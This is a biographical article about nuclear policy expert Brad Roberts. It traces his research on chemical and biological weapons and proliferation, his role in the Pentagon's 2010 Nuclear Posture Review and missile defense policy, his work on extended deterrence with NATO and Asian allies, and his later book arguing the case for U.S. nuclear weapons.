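# Brad Roberts: his career in proliferation research, Pentagon nuclear policy and the Center for Global Security Research

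## Who is Brad Roberts, and what did he work on before he joined the government?

Brad Roberts is an American specialist in nuclear weapons policy. Since September 2015 he has directed the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), a policy research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. From 2009 to 2013 he ran nuclear and missile defense policy at the Pentagon. While there, he was policy director of the Obama administration's reviews of both subjects, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Brad Roberts Bio* (2021).

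Nonproliferation here means policies meant to stop more states or groups from acquiring nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. Extended deterrence means promising to deter attacks on allies as well as on oneself, including by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States has made that promise to Japan and the members of NATO, among others. Strategic stability means that rivals have little incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to race to build more. Writers define it differently, and Roberts asked in part of a 2002 paper whether it was still the right goal.

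### Chemical weapons and a journal

The fullest account of Roberts's earlier career is the Department of Defense's *Brad Roberts*, a 26-page résumé from January 2009 that the Pentagon later released. He earned bachelor's degrees in international relations and German studies at Stanford in 1976 and a master's at the London School of Economics in 1981. His one government job before 2009 was in 1982, as an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress. There he wrote primers on Central America and the Caribbean, a report on the Falklands war, an issue brief on strategic arms talks and, in December, another on American preparations for chemical warfare.

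In 1983 Roberts moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, where he stayed until 1995 and came to specialize in chemical weapons. The United States was planning to modernize its stockpile with binary weapons, which are chemical munitions that keep two less dangerous ingredients apart until firing. By April 1984 he had coauthored a report for a House subcommittee on how that program would affect the spread of chemical weapons elsewhere. Much of his later writing about China also deals with how one country's weapons decisions change the calculations of others.

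Iraq brought Roberts's specialty a wider audience. On December 6, 1990, six weeks before the Gulf War began, he gave the House Armed Services Committee a statement titled "Iraqi Chemical and Biological Weapons: Embargo vs. War." In February 1991, during the war, the *Wall Street Journal* ran his article "Iraqi Chemical Weapons, as Overrated as Scuds." In 1992 the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, where he had been a research associate, published his monograph *Chemical Disarmament and International Security* as Adelphi Paper 267. Negotiators in Geneva finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, that year, and Roberts edited one volume on how to implement it and another on whether to ratify it.

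From 1988 to 1995 he also edited *The Washington Quarterly*, the think tank's journal of international affairs. The Cold War ended midway through his tenure, and he collected the debates that followed in six readers for MIT Press: *The New Democracies* (1990), *U.S. Foreign Policy After the Cold War* (1992), *U.S. Security in an Uncertain Era* (1993) and three in 1995, on weapons proliferation, the world economy, and order and disorder after the Cold War. The proliferation volume included a chapter on an encouraging case, the nuclear rapprochement between Argentina and Brazil. His own writing covered a wider range of subjects in these years than it did later. He wrote or edited several studies of democratization and human rights, a subject that does not appear on his résumé after 1991.

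He received his doctorate from Erasmus University Rotterdam in 1996, the same year his book *Weapons Proliferation and World Order After the Cold War* came out.

### From nonproliferation to "antiproliferation"

By 1993 Roberts thought the term "nonproliferation" was too narrow. In *From Nonproliferation to Antiproliferation*, an article in *International Security*, he proposed "antiproliferation" as the name for a strategy that would keep the traditional nonproliferation agenda and add measures to deal with the political and military consequences of proliferation that happened anyway.

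He began by redefining the problem. Non-nuclear weapons, technologies and capabilities mattered more in the 1990s than they had before, so a policy built around the nuclear bomb covered only part of the problem. He then asked what would determine the pace and character of further proliferation, and how those trends would affect the likelihood of conflict. He conceded that this part was speculative, since policymakers' choices or some catalytic event could change the trends. He concluded, also cautiously, that the effect on international order would be "inherently ambiguous but ultimately significant." He then set out an agenda that combined political, economic and military measures in one strategy.

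The argument is weakest in moving from the finding to the agenda, because if the effect of proliferation is ambiguous, it is hard to say how much military preparation it justifies. The agenda makes most sense as prudence, since a government that cannot tell where the spread of weapons will lead is wise to have several tools ready. The new word did not catch on. The Pentagon settled on "counterproliferation" at the end of 1993, and by 1997 Roberts was using that term in his own titles.

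Roberts was also interested in how deterrence and nonproliferation support each other. In his 1998 essay *Rethinking N + 1*, he returned to a famous 1961 article by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter. N was the number of countries that already had nuclear weapons, and "N + 1" was the next country to get them. For Europe, Wohlstetter favored relying on the American nuclear umbrella, which would meet the security needs of the NATO members most likely to build their own bombs. On this view, extended deterrence is itself a tool of nonproliferation. He thought disarmament would only feed Soviet ambitions, but that export controls and modest arms control had some use.

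Roberts also wrote about a more contentious question, whether nuclear threats should deter biological as well as nuclear attack. In April 1995 the Clinton administration pledged not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty unless they attacked together with a nuclear-armed state. Read literally, the pledge protected such a country even if it attacked with anthrax. That autumn Roberts wrote "The Case for Nuclear Deterrence of Biological Warfare" for an internet forum of the Henry L. Stimson Center, another Washington think tank. The dispute continued after the forum. According to the Nautilus Institute (2015), a research group in California, a later presidential directive reportedly allowed nuclear use against "rogue" states suspected of having access to weapons of mass destruction. General Lee Butler, a former head of US Strategic Command,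 called the nuclear answer to chemical or biological attack an "outmoded idea." He thought conventional retaliation would be more proportionate, less damaging to neighboring states and less horrific for civilians.

### At the Institute for Defense Analyses

In 1995 Roberts joined the research staff of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in Alexandria, Virginia. IDA does research for the defense secretary's office and the joint staff of the armed services, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Brad Roberts* (2001), so his readers were now largely the people who make military policy.

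Accounts differ on how long he stayed at the institute. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's 2015 article *Roberts takes reins of Laboratory think tank* puts his time there at twelve years, while Stanford University's *Brad Roberts* lists him there from 1995 to 2009, about fourteen years. The longer figure fits his résumé, where his think-tank post ends in 1995 and his papers for the institute run from 1996 to 2009.

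His first papers there continued his work on proliferation. They dealt with regional adversaries that had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and with the problems of fighting one, such as how to form a coalition and hold it together, whether there is a moral case for striking the weapons first, and how such a war could end. Biological weapons got the most attention, and the title of one 1999 paper refers to a scenario in which smallpox causes the "strategic collapse" of the United States. *Biological Weapons*, which Roberts and Moodie wrote for the National Defense University, described large gaps in American defenses: new technology had not yet reached the battlefield, and military plans seemed to assume that an enemy would not dare to use biological weapons, or that troops could operate around them as if they were chemical ones.

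Roberts began writing more about Asia in 1998. None of the institute papers he lists for 1996 and 1997 has China or Asia in its title, but three of the five for 1998 do, and both of those for 2001 concern nuclear weapons in East Asia. One reason may have been a new customer, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which the Pentagon set up in 1998 to deal with weapons of mass destruction. The agency commissioned a series of papers from him on the nuclear future. One of them, *Nuclear Multipolarity and Stability* (2000), is about a world with several nuclear powers instead of two. He also continued his work on biological weapons, and after September 11, 2001 he began writing papers on deterring terrorists.

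### China as a nuclear power

*China, Nuclear Weapons, and Arms Control* (Manning, Montaperto and Roberts 2000) was the most public product of the turn to China, though it was not part of the institute's contract work. It reported on a roundtable of about fifty people that the three men chaired in 1998 and 1999. Roberts's institute, the National Defense University and the Council on Foreign Relations sponsored the roundtable, and the Council published the report. The text gives only the three chairmen's views, and the members did not endorse it.

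Their main proposition was that over the next decade or so China's nuclear choices might matter to the United States at least as much as Russia's. On the numbers this looked odd. The estimates they printed gave Russia 22,500 warheads, the United States 12,070 and China 400, and by current estimates only six to twenty-four Chinese missiles could reach the continental United States. But China was the only one of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty whose arsenal was growing in both size and quality. It was also about to deploy long-range missiles on mobile launchers, which are much harder to find and destroy than missiles in silos. This modernization would continue whatever Washington did. What Washington might still influence was where it ended, and the chairmen saw five possibilities:

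- a small but modern force, with mobile missiles and better means of getting past defenses;
- a restored minimum deterrent, which would grow in step with American defenses so that about twenty warheads could still reach US targets;
- a force for regional dominance, to stay ahead of India and others in Asia without competing with the United States or Russia;
- a *force de frappe*, the French term for an independent nuclear force, big enough "to tear off an arm" of even the largest adversary;
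- a force on a par with America's.

They expected the Chinese debate to center on minimum deterrence, regional dominance and the *force de frappe*.

Chinese planners already worried that accurate American conventional weapons could destroy their few missiles on the ground. An American missile defense might then stop any that survived, leaving Washington free to dictate terms over Taiwan. American officials were debating how to stop missiles from "rogue" states without casting doubt on Russia's deterrent, and had hardly considered China. Analysts in Washington began arguing only in late 1999 about whether China was a "small Russia," whose deterrent the United States should leave intact, or a "big rogue," whose deterrent it should try to cancel out. Manning and colleagues warned that careless deployment could at worst lead to a large Chinese buildup, end Russian reductions and prompt China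 to help the rogue states defeat the defenses.

The chairmen recommended talks with Beijing, first about international security in general and later about arms control, and regular briefings for China on the negotiations between Washington and Moscow. Their expectations were low. They did not settle whether it is in America's interest for China to have a force that can survive a first strike and retaliate, and much of the rest depends on that. If the answer is no, it is hard to see what the United States could offer. The chairmen wrote that a lasting framework for negotiation was unlikely without agreement in Washington on this question.

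In *Tripolar Stability*, written for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Roberts (2002) examined the three-way problem in more detail. The Bush administration had just withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and had signed the Treaty of Moscow on nuclear reductions, which would expire in 2012. Roberts considered whether a contest among the United States, Russia and China would replace the old one between two superpowers. He thought "tripolar" was the wrong word, at least for the time being, because it implies tightly connected rivals, each backed by other countries, and only the United States had such allies. He preferred "triangular" because the three countries were connected, but only loosely.

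But Roberts described how it could tighten. If the United States aimed its defenses at China, China would probably deploy more and better versions of its new mobile missile, the DF-31. Russian planners watched China as well as America, and were already keeping missiles to which they could add warheads. A race between American defenses and Chinese missiles, which could start without any of the three countries wanting one, would also endanger Russia's acceptance of those defenses.

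Roberts sketched four paths to 2012. In the first, cooperation might continue smoothly, and in the second, it might continue with friction. In the third, a regional state or group might use weapons of mass destruction, leading one or more of the three powers to rebuild its arsenal without any contest among them. In the fourth, political relations might sour and a three-way competition begin. The path would depend partly on American choices. The administration, whose Pentagon was paying for the paper, wanted large forces in reserve against surprises and as much freedom of action as possible. Roberts objected that this freedom would make the United States less predictable, deepen Russian and Chinese suspicion and lead allies to hedge as well, making surprises more likely.

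The same concern shaped his treatment of strategic stability. The traditional tests are crisis stability, where neither side gains by striking first, and arms race stability, where neither gains by building more. The administration had deliberately set both aside, while Russia and China were reluctant to do so. Roberts noted that people increasingly used "stability" to mean predictable change. He concluded that strategic stability was still worth organizing policy around, as a means to other goals.

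Roberts then wrote papers, up to 2007, on missile defense, dissuading China from competition and how to conduct a nuclear dialogue with Beijing. By the time the Obama administration took office in January 2009, he also sat on the Threat Reduction Advisory Committee, which reports to a Pentagon undersecretary, and advised US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces.

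### Lead writer for the Strategic Posture Commission

Roberts's last large task before the Pentagon was for the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, which Congress created in 2008 to examine the country's long-term strategic posture. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees each named six of its twelve members. Former defense secretary William Perry was chairman, and James Schlesinger, who had held the same post, was vice-chairman. The commission's final report, *America's Strategic Posture* (2009), lists Roberts among the support staff as "Senior Researcher and Lead Writer." He was drafting for twelve people who disagreed about a great deal, so the text is a poor guide to his private opinions, though it does show that he could find wording both camps would sign.

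The commissioners endorsed a two-part strategy. The United States would keep an effective deterrent as long as other countries had nuclear weapons, while leading efforts to reduce arsenals and prevent proliferation. Perry called this by an older phrase, "lead but hedge." The commissioners wanted to keep the triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers for the immediate future, to seek a modest first agreement with Russia before the existing START treaty expired at the end of 2009, and to build missile defenses against regional aggressors without provoking Russia or China into adding to the threat. They gave great weight to assurance, or convincing allies that the United States will keep its promise to defend them. Like Wohlstetter in 1961, they regarded extended deterrence as part of nonproliferation.

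The commissioners were less worried about China than Roberts and his cochairmen had been nine years earlier. They wrote that Russia still overwhelmingly determined the size of American forces and that deterring even China required relatively little. So the forecast of 2000 had not come true within its decade, at least for force planning. It now looks right about the direction of change but too early. In *Tripolar Instability*, Litwak describes China's emergence as a nuclear peer of the United States and Russia, with a three-sided nuclear order replacing the two-sided one.

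The commission split over the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. The Senate had declined to ratify it in 1999. Supporters argued that the United States could keep its weapons reliable with data from past tests and the laboratories' computing and experiments. They also argued that the country had no plans to test anyway and that ratification would help against proliferation. Opponents believed that ratification could endanger American security. The two sides agreed only on how to prepare the Senate for another debate, beginning with a new assessment of the treaty's benefits, costs and risks.

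The United States Institute of Peace's May 6 press release, *Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States Issues Final* (2009), announced consensus on everything else. This slightly overstated the agreement. The commissioners also recorded a division over whether to return to the disarmament steps that the nuclear powers had accepted in 2000, and they disagreed about whether the conditions for abolishing nuclear weapons could ever exist.

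Spring (2009), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *Strategic Posture Commission's Report Provides Necessary Guidance to Congress*, complained that press coverage of the test ban dispute was hiding how much the commission's members had agreed on. Kristensen and Oelrich (2009), in *Lots of Hedging, Little Leading*, criticized the report for hedging too much and leading too little. They also noted that it was meant to help guide the new administration's Nuclear Posture Review, the formal statement of what American nuclear weapons are for and which forces the country needs. Roberts moved to the Pentagon that year, and his job there came to include directing the policy work on the review.

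## What did he do at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013?

Roberts was deputy assistant secretary of defense for nuclear and missile defense policy from April 2009 to March 2013, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. M. Elaine Bunn, a deterrence specialist from the National Defense University, succeeded him. In his remarks to a Senate hearing, *Looking Ahead to a Possible 2017 Nuclear Posture Review* (2016), Roberts gave 2014 as his final year in the post, but that looks like a slip.

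### The post and its powers

Roberts had an advisory job and reported to the assistant secretary for global strategic affairs, who reported to the under secretary for policy, who reported to the defense secretary. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Nuclear and Missile Defense Policy*, the holder of the post formulates, recommends and helps carry out policy on nuclear forces, missile defense, long-range conventional strike and arms control. This includes declaratory policy, which is what the government announces about when it would use nuclear weapons. Roberts had a principal deputy and two directors under him, one for nuclear policy and one for missile defense. His office also supported the negotiators of New START, the successor to the START treaty with Russia.

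The Pentagon's description of his office called his part in the two reviews "coordination," a more modest term than "policy director." At a meeting on April 8, 2010, two days after the nuclear review came out, he said he was one of two directors. The other came from the Joint Staff, which serves the country's senior military officers. According to his account, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Posture Review* (2010), officials from the State Department, Strategic Command, the nuclear weapons agency and other parts of the Pentagon jointly chaired working groups that produced options. Roughly half the process took place inside the Pentagon and half in debate among the agencies, which discussed declaratory policy first, then the forces, then the remaining elements one by one.

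A director in that position influences which questions come up, which options reach senior officials and how the draft reads. Others chose among the options. According to Collina's *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus*, Roberts told the meeting that his team had not handed the president a finished draft as the right answer, and Obama reportedly played a major role in the final wording. *Review provides deterrence, arms reduction roadmap* reports that Defense Secretary Robert Gates presented the result on April 6 with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the secretaries of state and energy. In his 2016 remarks, Roberts credited the breadth of the process, which Congress had required, with giving the leadership "ownership" of the main messages and making the agencies better at carrying them out.

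### The Nuclear Posture Review

Earlier administrations had carried out posture reviews in 1994 and 2001, but this was the first that the government published in unclassified form. Planners did classified modeling and war games for it, though Roberts said that the report itself had no classified version. It had five objectives:

- preventing nuclear proliferation and nuclear terrorism, which for the first time came at the top of the list;
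- reducing the role of nuclear weapons in American strategy;
- keeping strategic stability with Russia and China at lower numbers;
- strengthening deterrence in regions where the United States has allies, and reassuring those allies;
- keeping the arsenal safe, secure and effective by extending the life of existing warheads, without nuclear tests or new warheads.

The numbers came mostly from New START, which Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev signed in Prague on the morning of the Council's meeting. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and gave them seven years to comply. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the United States could keep all three legs of its triad at that level. The administration also decided to put only one warhead on each land-based missile and to retire the nuclear version of the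 Tomahawk, a cruise missile for submarines. It wanted a further agreement with Russia that would also cover short-range weapons and warheads in storage.

The Bush administration had made it a goal to "reduce reliance" on nuclear weapons, and Roberts thought the armed services had concluded that the nuclear mission no longer mattered much. He told the meeting that his team had therefore "scrubbed" the phrase from the new report, and that the aim was to reduce the roles and numbers of the weapons while strengthening deterrence wherever they still had a role. The executive summary still refers in passing to "reduced reliance on nuclear weapons," but the phrase is not among the report's objectives.

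In the most disputed sentence, the administration declared that the "fundamental role" of U.S. nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack on the United States, its allies and its partners. That wording left room for lesser roles. Disarmament advocates had wanted "sole purpose," which would have ruled out threatening to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional, chemical or biological attack. The administration promised only to work toward conditions in which it could safely adopt that policy.

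Officials had fought over whether to limit nuclear weapons to deterring nuclear-armed states or keep a nuclear option against chemical and biological attack, according to NTI's *US Nuclear Posture Reviews*. The Washington Times (2010) reported that officials regarded the outcome as a setback for Vice President Joe Biden and aides who favored the narrower role. Roberts's own position is less clear. He had argued for nuclear deterrence of biological attack in 1995, which suggests sympathy with those who wanted to keep the option, but he may have changed his mind by 2009, and as a director he had to draft what his superiors would accept.

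### How the pledge works

The review also revised an older U.S. pledge, known as a negative security assurance. The United States promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear state that belongs to the Nonproliferation Treaty and complies with its nuclear nonproliferation obligations. The new version added the compliance requirement and dropped the 1995 pledge's exception for attacks made together with a nuclear-armed state.

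Suppose a non-nuclear member of the treaty, in good standing, attacks an American base with the nerve gas sarin. The pledge still applies, so the United States has ruled out a nuclear response. It threatens a "devastating" conventional response instead and says it will hold the responsible leaders and commanders accountable. The attack would violate the ban on chemical weapons, but the country would keep its protection because the pledge depends only on compliance with nuclear obligations.

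If the same country used anthrax, the pledge would still cover it. But the administration reserved the right to adjust the pledge if the spread of biological weapons and the state of American defenses warranted it. That wording refers to trends in the threat, not a single attack. Still, a president could withdraw the pledge in a crisis, and an attacker would have to take that into account.

If the attacker is in breach of its nuclear obligations, as Washington considered Iran to be, the pledge does not apply, and a nuclear response to either attack remains possible. The administration described a "narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might still deter non-nuclear attacks by such states, but said it would consider using them only in extreme circumstances to defend vital interests. The pledge does not provide for an outside body to judge compliance, so in practice that decision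 is Washington's.

Critics on the right thought this weakened deterrence. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, writing in the *Washington Post* that week, imagined an anthrax or nerve gas attack that left a city full of dead, and a president asking lawyers whether the attacker was up to date with its nuclear inspections. In the review, the administration argued that American conventional superiority, missile defenses and better protection against chemical and biological weapons had made nuclear threats less necessary for deterring such attacks. It also expected treaty members to cooperate more in return. The Arms Control Association's *Obama's NPR* quotes testimony that James Miller, the Pentagon's second-ranking policy official, gave to the House Armed Services Committee on April 14. Miller said several treaty members had complained that the American posture made it harder for them to accept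 steps such as stricter inspections.

Krauthammer had found a real oddity in the rule, since the U.S. response to the same attack would depend on whether the attacker was meeting its nuclear nonproliferation obligations. His objection is weaker in practice, because the pledge did not cover Iran and North Korea, the two states that worried Washington most, and a country it did cover would still risk the destruction of its government by conventional means.

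At the Council's meeting, a questioner asked whether the pledge meant the United States was now threatening Iran even though it had no nuclear weapons. Robert Einhorn, the State Department's adviser on nonproliferation, replied that the pledge rewarded countries that complied and changed nothing for the others.

### "Ratifies the status quo"

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and a leading advocate of abolition, said that the review largely ratified the status quo, and another questioner raised this criticism with the panel. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, called the review "transitional, not transformational." Obama had committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons in Prague a year earlier, and expectations had been high.

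Einhorn accepted that the report was not revolutionary. He said that going further or faster would have unsettled allies and might have led some to want their own nuclear weapons. He also admitted that domestic politics played a part, because the administration needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify New START and, it hoped, the test ban treaty.

Roberts objected to how the status quo had been described. He said it included a decade in which Congress could not agree on maintaining the arsenal, plans for new weapons with new military missions, and a classified policy that people had read as a commitment to early and frequent nuclear use. Compared with that, he thought the changes were "substantial and real." This answers a somewhat different question, because Roberts was comparing the review with what Bush had done, while Blair was asking whether it matched what Obama had said in Prague.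 Roberts's better argument was that the new declaratory policy was credible because it reflected what the president believed he would actually do and matched the military advice he would probably get.

The administration also left missiles ready to launch at short notice. Cartwright blamed the hardware, saying that changes to the existing missiles might cost a couple of billion dollars and would be ready no sooner than the next generation of missiles. He preferred to give the president more time to decide by modernizing the warning sensors and command systems, because he thought the current ones wasted about half the time available.

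Roberts conceded in June 2016 that the review represented what officials thought they could achieve "under certain optimistic assumptions," according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Posture Review Architect* (2016). By then Russia had refused a further cut of one-third, and China would not discuss strategic stability.

### Missile defense by numbers

The Ballistic Missile Defense Review came out on February 1, 2010, two months before the Nuclear Posture Review. It was the first comprehensive American review of missile defense. Miller presented it to the press. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Official details results of missile review*, he said that the defenses were for regional adversaries such as North Korea and Iran, and that the United States did not intend them to affect the strategic balance with Russia or China.

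In public, Roberts defended the policy before the Senate Armed Services Committee. He began his first written testimony, *Statement of Dr. Brad Roberts* (2011), by warning that Iran and North Korea might one day have missiles that could reach the United States, though nobody knew when. Shorter-range missiles, he said, already threatened American forces and allies and were multiplying quickly. The administration therefore wanted to defend both the United States and its forces and allies abroad, with equipment that it could move as threats changed. It also promised to test new systems realistically before deploying them and to keep costs sustainable.

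Conservatives thought the homeland was getting too little missile defense. In *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2010), the Heritage Foundation called the effort "less-than-robust" and warned that Iran's space rockets had much in common with long-range missiles. Roberts replied that thirty ground-based interceptors, nearly all in Alaska, already protected the country against a limited attack. If the threat grew faster than expected, a field of silos under construction at Fort Greely, Alaska, would have room for eight more interceptors. The Pentagon was also mothballing six older silos there instead of dismantling them, and could have them working again within two years.

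His claim that the country was "currently protected" referred to a threat that did not yet exist. He said in his second testimony, *Statement of Dr. Brad Roberts* (2012), that neither Iran nor North Korea had successfully tested an intercontinental missile or shown that it had a warhead for one. He had also told senators in 2011 that test failures had upset the assumptions behind a planned purchase of 52 interceptors, and that the Pentagon could not say how many it would need until it had investigated the latest failure.

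Obama chose the plan for Europe before the review was finished. In September 2009 he replaced Bush's plan for ten large interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic with the European Phased Adaptive Approach. It relied on successive versions of a smaller interceptor, the Standard Missile 3 (SM-3), first on ships and then also on land. The review set out the plan in detail, and Roberts reported on its progress.

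| Phase | Date | Main additions | Progress by April 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011 | Ships with SM-3 Block IA; a forward radar | In place, with the radar at Kürecik, Turkey |
| 2 | 2015 | Land site in Romania; Block IB | Agreement with Romania in force |
| 3 | 2018 | Land site in Poland; Block IIA, covering all of NATO Europe | Agreement with Poland in force |
| 4 | 2020, then 2021 | Block IIB, for an early shot at Iranian intercontinental missiles | Concept development |

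Roberts blamed Congress for the year's delay to the fourth phase. He was defending a request for $9.7 billion in fiscal year 2013 and $47.4 billion over five years, less than the year before, and he acknowledged that the cuts carried some risk. *Ballistic Missile Defense*, a January 2011 report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, had already found that the Pentagon had not established what the European plan would cost over its lifetime. Without that figure, it is difficult to know whether a program is financially sustainable, as the review required.

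Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel changed the plan on March 15, 2013, the month Roberts left. After a North Korean satellite launch and nuclear test, Hagel announced fourteen more interceptors for Alaska. That number matches the eight spare places and six mothballed silos that Roberts had described two years earlier, so that part of the preparation proved useful. Hagel also dropped the Block IIB interceptor, and with it the fourth phase that Roberts had told senators the administration was committed to.

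### Russia's complaint

Russia feared that the European defenses would eventually weaken its nuclear deterrent. The fourth phase was the main basis for this concern, since an interceptor that can hit an Iranian intercontinental missile might also hit some Russian ones. At the Council's meeting in 2010, Roberts had said that Russia and China most feared sudden technical advances by the United States, and that Americans needed to stop being defensive and telling them not to worry.

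Two years later his testimony was closer to the reassurance he had criticized. The United States had explained to Russia that the defenses did not negate its deterrent, and had proposed two joint centers in Europe for missile defense cooperation. But it would accept no limits on its defenses, would deploy all four phases, and would give Russia no command over the defense of NATO territory. Roberts reported "no breakthroughs." That was unsurprising given those terms, since Russia wanted some assurance about what the system could do and the Americans were offering information about what they intended. The administration had also tried to open a dialogue with China about missile defense, with little success.

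### Working with the allies

In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's 2015 article on his appointment there, Roberts singled out the strengthening of extended deterrence and assurance during these years. He said this had meant "leading NATO's review" of its deterrence and defense posture and creating comparable arrangements with Japan and South Korea.

The difficult question in NATO was what to do with the American nuclear bombs stored in Europe, some of which allied aircraft would deliver in a war. The German government had announced in 2009 that it would seek the removal of those in Germany. When asked at the Council's meeting whether the bombs performed any military mission that other American forces could not, Cartwright said no. Roberts then asked what targets any NATO weapon had, nuclear or not, when the alliance had no enemy. He thought the bombs were valuable because they let allies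 share burdens and risks. If NATO gave them up, some members would see it as a sign that the others were less willing to defend them. This makes the bombs hard to replace with a submarine in the Atlantic, but it also makes the case for them depend heavily on what allies believe, which can change.

NATO's leaders ordered the posture review at their Lisbon summit in November 2010 and approved the result in Chicago in May 2012. They called nuclear weapons a core component of the alliance's capabilities, alongside conventional forces and missile defense, and judged the existing nuclear posture adequate. They were willing to consider reducing the alliance's short-range nuclear weapons if Russia, which had many more, took reciprocal steps. This was close to what Roberts had argued for. But the description of him as "leading" needs some qualification, because his office supported the assistant secretary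 who chaired the High Level Group, NATO's senior advisory body on nuclear policy, and all twenty-eight members had to agree to the text.

Asia had nothing like NATO, so the United States dealt with each ally separately. It had to reassure some of them about the retirement of the nuclear Tomahawk, because the Strategic Posture Commission had reported that they would be very concerned to lose it. Reassurance became more urgent in 2010, when North Korea sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and later shelled an inhabited island. That year the United States and Japan began a regular Extended Deterrence Dialogue among foreign and defense officials, and in October the American and South Korean defense ministers agreed to create an Extended Deterrence Policy Committee. These bodies let allies question American planners and discuss how the two governments would respond to a nuclear crisis.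 The allies had no share in the weapons and no say over their use, so the bodies were "comparable" to NATO's arrangements only as a means of consultation. The Korean committee's work led to a joint strategy for deterring North Korean nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, which the two countries' defense ministers signed in October 2013, seven months after Roberts had left.

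## What case did he make for nuclear weapons after leaving office?

In September 2013, six months after leaving the Pentagon, Roberts joined Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation as a consulting professor and William Perry Fellow. During the fellowship, which lasted until December 2014, he wrote *The Case for U.S. Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*. Stanford University Press published it in December 2015, and it won a Choice award for outstanding academic titles of 2016.

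The fellowship was named after Perry, the former defense secretary who had chaired the Strategic Posture Commission. The same press published Perry's nuclear memoir that year, and Lodal (2016) reviewed it together with Roberts's book in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons*. Perry had called since 2007 for a serious effort to eliminate all nuclear weapons, while Roberts thought that dreams of disarmament had made Americans complacent about the weapons they still relied on.

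### An argument from experience

Roberts argued against the common view that the United States can and should do more to cut its arsenal and reduce the role of nuclear weapons in its strategy. Supporters of that view had made historical, political and moral arguments for it. Roberts objected that they had ignored what happened after the Cold War, when the United States tried to adapt deterrence and create conditions in which every nuclear power could make further reductions.

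The United States had about 21,000 nuclear weapons in late 1991. In a May 2018 talk on Capitol Hill, *Proliferation, Deterrence and Strategic Decisions*, Roberts said the country had cut its Cold War force by 85 percent and withdrawn 97 percent of the weapons it kept in Europe in 1990. Washington also took what he called a "laissez faire" attitude to Russian and Chinese forces. It built missile defenses against North Korea and Iran, and accepted that Moscow and Beijing would adjust their arsenals in response.

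Russia, China and North Korea did not respond as Washington had hoped. Roberts called 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, a turning point in relations with Moscow. He wrote that the Russian military had kept planning for war with the West, while the West had stopped treating Russia as a military problem. China was making progress on nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, and North Korea was building a nuclear arsenal. Roberts concluded that the other nuclear powers were not prepared to join in reductions, and that further cuts by the United States alone would harm the country and its allies.

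Those are separate claims, and the evidence for the second is thinner. Russia and China did not follow, which suggests that American restraint does not bring reciprocity, but this does not show that a smaller American force would be less safe. Roberts based that claim on how other governments would interpret the cuts. Michael Krepon, a cofounder of the Stimson Center, summarized this part of the book in Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2016). By his summary, falling behind Russia would send the wrong signal to Vladimir Putin and to allies in Europe, and cutting close to China's numbers might tempt Beijing to seek parity.

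Roberts called his policy a "balanced approach." It paired deterrence with efforts to reduce nuclear dangers, as the Strategic Posture Commission had. In practice, it meant carrying out the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review in full. He supported replacing all three legs of the triad, buying new aircraft that can carry nuclear or conventional bombs, and keeping missile defenses near allies. He did not endorse new low-yield warheads or the return of short-range nuclear weapons to South Korea.

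Reviewers described his position differently. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, read the book as a moderate case in which disarmament remained the long-term aim. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *America Needs Nuclear Weapons—and the World Needs Us to Have Them* stressed the book's argument about assuring allies and noted that Roberts offered no new security paradigm. Moenster, an Air Force lieutenant colonel writing in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, told supporters of abolition that Roberts shared their ideals but thought present threats ruled them out. Moenster mainly criticized Roberts for writing too little about a nuclear Iran and the further proliferation it might cause.

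### Theories of victory

The book's most distinctive idea is the "theory of victory," a state's account of how its actions in a war would lead the enemy to accept its terms. Roberts developed it in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020), a monograph he wrote at Livermore. As in war games, Red stands for the adversary (Russia, China or North Korea) and Blue for the United States and its allies.

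He took his idea of victory from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. As Roberts read him, a war reaches its "culminating point" when one side's leaders decide that the stakes no longer justify the losses and risks of fighting on. Red could therefore win without defeating the American military, by bringing Washington to that decision first. Roberts added the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu's idea that the best victory comes without fighting. He thought all three adversaries would much rather frighten the United States into restraint than test their theories in a war.

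A theory of victory is narrower than a strategy, which matches goals with methods and resources. The theory explains why using those methods and resources would change the enemy's mind. Roberts thought American strategies tended to leave that explanation unstated, so nobody could test it. In 2018 the National Defense Strategy Commission, a bipartisan panel reporting to Congress, had warned that the United States could lose a war with Russia or China. Roberts blamed that risk more on a lack of ideas than on a lack of weapons.

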